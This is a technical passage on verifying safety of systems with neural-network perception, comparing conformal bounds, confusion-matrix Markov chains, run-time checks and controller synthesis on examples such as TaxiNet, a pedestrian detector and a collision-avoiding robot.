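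### The mountain car and the racing car

The team tested the method on two simulated systems, with a target of 95%. The first was the mountain car, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley and a network estimates its position from images. They blurred the images to make the network less accurate than in training. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. They used 4,000 runs of each system and reserved half for testing.

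They compared their limits with an earlier conformal method whose limits depend on the time step instead of the state. The table gives the version of each method with the smallest sets:

| System and type of limit | Total size of sets | Guaranteed distance from walls | Test runs within limits | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, by state (7 regions) | 4.360 | – | 95.2% | 256 hours |
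| Mountain car, by time step | 5.508 | – | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, by state (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time step | 2.469 m² | 19.8 cm | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, limits by state made the sets 21% smaller, but verification took over five times as long. The size of the sets depended heavily on the number of regions. With only two regions, the total size was about 9.5 to 9.8, much larger than with limits by time step.

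The gain for the racing car was small, about half a percent in area and one centimetre in distance from the walls. The result still guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds.

Much of the verification time for the racing car came from its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the estimate could lead to either, the analysis must follow both branches. The team merged similar branches to keep at most 300. A maximum of 100 gave the same distance from the walls in 109 hours, but a maximum of 25 reduced that distance to 9 centimetres.

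The guarantee applies only to new runs with the same controller, starting conditions and image quality. If the controller changes, engineers have to collect another set of runs, whereas they can at least try reusing an existing confusion matrix.

### Comparison with the matrix approach

Contracts and reachability analysis work directly with continuous positions, angles and speeds, so they avoid the 3.2-metre sideways jumps of the TaxiNet model. The confusion matrix needs a finite set of states, as does the published algorithm for the weakest assumption. However, model checking takes seconds on a small chain, compared with days for the reachability analysis. Interval Markov models can also account for motion within a bin.

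Probabilities have the clearest advantage when large errors are rare. In the lane example with independent errors, about 9.5% of 100-step runs contain at least one 3-metre error. A conformal limit at the 95% level would therefore have to be 3 metres, which is too large for a safety proof. A limit at the 90% level could exclude these errors, but it would guarantee only that the car stays in its lane with probability 0.9. A Markov chain with fine enough bins can compute the true probability, 0.9999, because it includes the car's recovery after a single error.

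Neither approach can rule out errors that are absent from the data. A conformal guarantee at the one-in-a-million level needs at least 999,999 runs, even with a single region.

Bounds clearly handle dependence between time steps better than probabilities do. A contract that always holds makes the system safe for any sequence of errors. The conformal method uses one value per run and region, so errors within a run can be correlated in any way, provided the runs are independent. The Markov chain needs extra variables and ordered data to account for such correlation.

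**Form of the guarantee.** The methods lead to different kinds of statement:

| Method | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Contract or weakest assumption | If the network always meets the requirement, the system never fails |
| Conformal bounds with reachability | With probability at least 95%, the system stays within these sets for 50 steps |
| Confusion matrix and Markov chain | With these error rates, the system fails within 29 moves with probability 0.47 |

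A contract can cover unlimited time but gives no measure of risk when the network violates it. The conformal result is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the true value may be much higher. The Markov chain gives an estimate that developers can use to compare two imperfect networks. Any of these results can be checked by simulating the real network.

For a system with few states, it seems sensible to begin by computing the weakest assumption, which takes little computation and no images. The engineer can then measure how often the network violates it. If the chance of a violation is at most *q* at each step, the chance of any violation in *T* steps is at most *Tq*, however the errors depend on one another. With *q* = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.001, which may be low enough that the engineer doesn't need a Markov chain. TaxiNet violates one of the assumption's requirements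 on a quarter of the relevant images, so the bound is useless after a few steps in the state where that requirement applies, and the engineer needs the probabilities.

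## Using the model to choose thresholds, run-time checks and controllers

A developer can use the Markov chain to compare designs before building them. Changing a detector's threshold, adding a run-time check or replacing the controller changes the chain, and the model checker then computes a new failure probability.

### Setting a detector's operating point

An object detector gives each candidate object a score and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real pedestrians, which raises recall, but also raises more false alarms, which lowers precision. Each threshold is an operating point with its own confusion matrix, so a developer can build one chain per threshold and compare them.

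Badithela and colleagues tried this in their 2021 example of a car approaching a stretch of pavement. The pavement lies beside cell 57 of the road, and the car has three requirements:

1. If there is no pedestrian, the car must not stop in cell 56.
2. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56.
3. The car must not stop in any earlier cell.

They wrote the confusion matrix as a function of pedestrian recall *r* and precision *p*. A pedestrian is recognised with probability *r*, and the misses are split equally between "object" and "empty". When there is no pedestrian, the detector reports one with probability

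*r*(1/*p* − 1)/2.

When the car's top speed was five cells per step, operating points with higher recall and lower precision made it more likely to stop for a pedestrian. They also made it more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement, which breaks the first requirement.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a car that never exceeds one cell per step. This car can stop within a single step, so only its last report before cell 56 matters. For two illustrative operating points, the probabilities of behaving correctly are:

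| Operating point | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.6, precision 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Recall 0.9, precision 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

To combine the two columns, the developer needs to know how often a pedestrian is waiting. If a pedestrian is waiting on one approach in ten, the car meets the whole specification with probability 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.93 with the first detector and 0.72 with the second, so raising recall has made the car less likely to meet its specification. The second detector gives the higher probability only if a pedestrian is waiting on more than 47% of approaches.

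This comparison treats an unnecessary stop and a failure to stop for a pedestrian as equally bad. If a pedestrian is waiting one time in ten, the high-recall detector is the better choice when a failure to stop counts as more than eight times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

The combined probability is an even worse guide to choosing a speed. In the team's results, faster cars were less likely to stop, whether or not a pedestrian was waiting. With the detector from their main example, a car that starts at ten cells per step stops for a pedestrian only 9% of the time. But if pedestrians are waiting on one approach in ten, and objects and empty pavements are equally common on the rest, this car meets its specification with probability 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the car limited to one cell per step. A developer who maximised the combined probability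 would therefore choose the faster car.

Setting a minimum probability for each requirement is safer. The developer can discard every operating point that falls below the minimum for the pedestrian requirement, then choose the remaining one with the fewest unnecessary stops.

Recall and precision also don't show which wrong answer the detector gives. The main example's detector recognises two pedestrians in three. If it reported every missed pedestrian as an object, the fast car would keep slowing down and stop with probability 0.67. If it reported every missed pedestrian as an empty pavement, the probability of stopping would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017. Designers should therefore use the whole confusion matrix to choose the threshold.

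### Working back to a minimum recall

The calculation can also run in the other direction, from a system requirement to a requirement on the detector. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* does this for the same car by generating many confusion matrices, computing the safety probability for each, and fitting a straight line below the results. For a pedestrian recall of at least 0.6, the line is

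safety probability ≥ 1.58 × recall − 0.622.

The example requires a safety probability of 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*) when the crossing is *d* units away, for *d* from 1 to 10. Substituting this into the line gives a minimum recall of 1.02 − 0.063*d*, which is about 0.96 at one unit and 0.71 at five. The team that trains the detector can aim for these figures without knowing how the controller works.

The corresponding line for objects is nearly flat, at 0.93 + 0.068 × recall. Raising object recall from 0.3 to 1 adds less than 0.05 to the guaranteed probability, while raising pedestrian recall from 0.6 to 1 lifts it from 0.33 to 0.96. Work on improving object recall would therefore be largely wasted in this design. The lines come from sampled matrices, so the probability for a matrix outside the sample could fall below them, and the developer should run the model checker on the finished detector's own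 matrix.

### A run-time check for TaxiNet

A run-time check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet. They took 5,554 images that were separate from the main test set and marked each one as bad if TaxiNet's position estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or its heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. They then used a tool called Prophecy to train a decision tree that separates the bad images from the good ones, based on the values of the 160 neurons in three late layers.

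Each branch of the tree gives a rule. One published rule combines eight conditions on seven neurons, such as "neuron 85 in the first layer is at most −0.998". It matched 755 of the images, and TaxiNet was wrong on every one. The team kept the rules that matched many images and rejected any new image that satisfied one of them. This check adds little computation because the network already calculates these neuron values.

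On the main test set, the check rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 18%. Recounting TaxiNet's answers on the remaining 9,125 gives a new perception model:

| | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position bin | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading bin | 70% | 76% |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Pointing straight, reported left | 30.4% | 25.1% |
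| Pointing right, reported left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Right of the line, reported centre | 33.9% | 36.9% |

The largest improvement is in the error that usually causes the second wrong turn in the hand calculation, in which TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one. The check removed 135 of the 211 images with this error. The last row gets worse because most of the images that the check rejected from the right bin had the correct position and probably failed on their heading.

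Repeating the two-move calculation with the accepted images lowers the probability of a wrong right turn at the centre from 0.266 to 0.238. The probability of a second one falls from 0.037 to 0.018. The aircraft then exceeds the heading limit within two moves with probability

0.2376 × 0.0178 ≈ 0.0042,

compared with 0.0098 without the check. (For the centre position, the published table lists 2,984 correct reports, but the row total and the printed probability of 0.909 both imply 2,894.) A gain of six percentage points in heading accuracy has more than halved this risk, because the check happens to remove the errors that matter most to the controller.

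The 0.0042 figure holds only if the system gets an acceptable image before each move. The system's response to a rejected image is just as important to the design.

### When a rejected scene stays rejected

In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the system takes another reading after a rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. Each reading passes with probability 0.821, independently of the one before, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.1785¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The team conclude that the system will very rarely abort.

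Ten readings of the same stretch of taxiway are unlikely to be independent, because a shadow that causes the first rejection will probably cause the next nine. The two extremes, and a case between them, look like this:

| Successive rejections | Abort before one move | Abort within 29 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00000003 | 0.000001 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.04 |
| A rejected scene stays rejected | 0.18 | 0.997 |

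The last column assumes that each move brings a new scene. If rejected scenes stay rejected, the aircraft almost never completes 29 moves. The developer can find out which row is closest to the truth by checking how often one rejection follows another in a short video.

Repeating a reading also has no downside in the model, because the aircraft stays where it is while the system tries again. A real aircraft would keep rolling without a new steering command. A better model would move the aircraft during each rejected reading, or have it slow down.

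The check's acceptance rate also varies between states. It passed 95% of images with a left heading but only 79% of those with a straight heading. The model uses the average rate for every state, although Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a separate rate for each would be more precise.

A check that rejected every image would reduce the probability of leaving the taxiway to zero, so the failure probability means little without the probability of aborting. For a taxiing aircraft, aborting can mean stopping. An aircraft about to land needs a different fallback, and the chain should include the risk of using it.

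### Passing the check's result to the controller

The TaxiNet check either accepts an image or discards it. DeepDECS, the controller-synthesis method of Calinescu and colleagues, keeps every input and reports to the controller whether it passed. The controller can then rely on the classifier's output when the input passed and act more cautiously when it did not.

Their main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. (The network receives the other agent's relative position, speed and direction as numbers, so there is no camera in this example.)

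They used two checks. The first passes an input if the network's confidence is at least 0.8, after a calibration step that makes the confidence values match observed accuracy. The second passes an input if a mathematical bound proves that no change smaller than a set size would alter the network's answer. With *n* checks there are 2ⁿ combinations of results, and each has its own confusion matrix. The perception model gives the joint probability of a report and a combination of check results *v*:

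α(*s*, *ŝ*, *v*) = C_*v*[*s*, *ŝ*] / (number of all inputs with true state *s*).

The table below gives the published counts for 49,000 test inputs with the confidence check alone. The last column is the chance that the robot is actually on a collision course, calculated from the counts and the 25% rate of collision courses in the team's model.

| Report | On collision course (5,621) | Not on collision course (43,379) | Chance of a real collision course |
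|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision", passes | 2,302 (0.410) | 1,266 (0.029) | 82% |
| "Collision", fails | 2,786 (0.496) | 8,447 (0.195) | 46% |
| "Clear", fails | 353 (0.063) | 8,571 (0.198) | 10% |
| "Clear", passes | 180 (0.032) | 25,095 (0.579) | 2% |

Each column of probabilities adds up to 1. The worked example in the journal version instead divides by the number of inputs with the same check result, which gives 0.93 for the first entry. Those probabilities add up to 2 for each true state, so a reader rebuilding the chain should use the formula.

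The check lets the controller distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one, instead of relying only on the fact that a "collision" report is right 57% of the time and a "clear" report 96% of the time.

### Choosing the controller

DeepDECS starts with a Markov chain, written in PRISM's language, that assumes perfect perception. A program adds the network's report and the check results to this chain. The controller's decisions remain unknown parameters, here the probability of waiting after each of the four kinds of report. The true state stays in the chain so that PRISM can count collisions, but the decisions may depend only on information a real controller would have.

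The user then sets constraints and objectives. The robot must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9 (0.75 in the 2022 preprint). Among controllers that meet this constraint, the method looks for those that make collisions rare and journeys short. These aims conflict, so the result is a set of Pareto-optimal controllers, meaning that no other controller does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. For the robot, the team tried all 14,641 (11⁴) combinations of the four waiting probabilities, varying each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

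The parameters in the published model are enough to work out a few controllers by hand. The other agent is nearby with probability 0.8 at each look, a wait takes 5 seconds, travelling takes 9.95 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57. Assuming that the robot collides whenever it proceeds on a collision course, the results are:

| Controller | Journey without collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 0.800 | 10.5 s |
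| Waits after every "collision" report | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
| Proceeds only after a "clear" report that passes the check | 0.988 | 14.0 s |
| No check; also waits after 83% of "clear" reports | 0.988 | 22.6 s |
| Perfect perception | 1.000 | 11.2 s |

Without the check, the robot needs over eight seconds more for the same level of safety, because it has to wait at random after reports that are mostly correct.

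Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse. The controller can always ignore the new result, and even a check that is consistently wrong is useful once we know how often it is wrong. The proof assumes the probabilities are exact. In practice they are estimated from test inputs, and each added check divides the same inputs among more cells, which makes the estimates less precise. One cell in the table above already has only 180 inputs.

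Any result a controller achieves with the network is provably achievable with perfect perception. Developers can therefore start by checking whether any controller meets the requirements in the perfect-perception chain. If none does, a better network will not help, and the vehicle or the requirements have to change.

### What the case studies found

In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. It has to keep both expected risk and expected nuisance below fixed limits over a 45-minute trip. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates found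 so far.

Calinescu and colleagues compared the setups by measuring how far each set of controllers was from the set for perfect perception. Their preprint gives the average distances, where smaller is better. The two columns use different units.

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

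Using just one of the checks brings most of the benefit, and which one is better depends on the application. Running time differs more clearly, as the confidence check took about 0.2 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while both checks together took up to 110 milliseconds. A delay of 110 milliseconds is short enough for monitoring a driver but could be too long for steering a car.

The team also designed controllers assuming that the network is always right. For the robot, only two of these controllers appeared to meet the 0.9 constraint, and for the driver alerts, none appeared to meet both limits. In both cases, the controllers' actual performance differed from the predictions.

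For the preprint, the team ran the robot controllers in their simulator on 100 journeys at each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The measured collision rates and times moved closer to the predictions as the journeys got longer. This is good evidence that the chain and the search work as intended, but weaker evidence about a real warehouse, because the test inputs used to build the confusion matrices came from the same simulator.

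A controller chosen this way fits only one version of the network. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to systems whose network changes during operation. After an update, the extended method measures the new network's error rates and uses PRISM to synthesise a new controller.

### Which images to collect next

The model can also guide data collection. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest adding images when the confidence intervals are too wide, and using the confusion matrices to choose them. The matrices show where the network makes errors, but finding which errors affect the result requires a sensitivity analysis.

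The sensitivity of the failure probability *P* to an entry α is how much *P* changes when α changes slightly and the probability of a correct report is adjusted to match. Multiplying this sensitivity by half the width of α's 95% confidence interval shows how much α contributes to the uncertainty in *P*.

For TaxiNet without the run-time check, three entries account for nearly all of the risk within two moves:

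| True state and report | Rate | Images in row | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing right, reported left | 0.107 | 1,972 | 0.090 | ±0.0012 |
| Right of the line, reported centre | 0.339 | 3,304 | 0.028 | ±0.0005 |
| Pointing straight, reported left | 0.304 | 7,035 | 0.031 | ±0.0003 |

Independent uncertainties add as squares, so the first entry accounts for about 82% of the total variance. Doubling the number of right-heading images, by adding 1,972, would narrow the interval for *P* by about 23%. Adding 1,972 images in the test set's current proportions would narrow it by only 8%. These figures assume that the images are independent, so the new ones should come from new taxi runs.

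Images for training answer a different need, which is to lower the failure probability itself. Most of the two-move risk is the product of these three error rates and the probability of recognising the centre position:

0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0093.

Halving any one of the three error rates would therefore roughly halve the risk. The developer can choose whichever error is easiest to correct, even if it contributes little to the uncertainty. The training images must differ from the test images, or the new confusion matrix will understate the classifier's errors.

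For longer runs, the developer can raise each of the 34 entries slightly in turn and rerun PRISM each time. All the reruns together take a few seconds. The analysis should use the run length that matters in service, because errors that lead the aircraft off the taxiway have no effect in the first two moves. The developer must also repeat the analysis when the controller changes. For an entry with a count of zero, the developer should use the upper limit of about 3/*n*.

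### Testing a controller that the model selected

An optimiser searches for the controller with the best computed score, and that score can be high because the controller is good or because the model is wrong in its favour. Model error becomes a more likely explanation as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a developer tests 100 controllers in 500 independent runs each, and all have a true failure rate of 10%. The best of them will appear to fail in only about 6.6% of runs. Controllers scored on the same confusion matrix share most of the error in their scores, so the effect is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

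Empty cells are one source of such mistakes. TaxiNet's confusion matrix has no cases of a left heading reported as right, so in the chain the aircraft is never pointing left when the report is "right". An optimised controller could therefore turn sharply left after every "right" report without adding to the computed risk. If the error occurs in service, that turn takes the aircraft past its heading limit.

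An optimiser can gain more by exploiting the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of images and the optimiser may choose how many readings the controller takes before acting on the majority. In a chain with independent errors, the majority of five readings is wrong less than 1% of the time, and taking more readings lowers the computed error rate further. If the errors persist across readings, all five are wrong together and the true rate remains 10%. The optimiser would then choose a slower controller that is no safer. The same assumption can overstate the benefit of having the robot wait and look again, because the chain draws a new report after every wait.

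Two precautions take little extra work. The developer can choose the controller using one half of the labelled images and recompute its failure probability with the other half, which exposes a controller that depends on chance features of the first half. The developer can also rank controllers by the upper end of the interval for their failure probability, which penalises those that rely on confusion-matrix cells with few images. Neither precaution reveals persistent errors or images that appear only because the new controller drives differently.

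Finding those requires running the real network with the selected controller. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) includes this step in the design process and uses lane keeping as an example. The method fits a simple perception model, designs a controller for it, and searches for failures in simulation with the full perception system. If it finds any, it uses them to refit the perception model and designs a new controller.

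This loop corrects the errors the search finds, but each round also fits the design more closely to the simulated cases. The final controller still needs the validation procedure described earlier, on runs not used to choose it.
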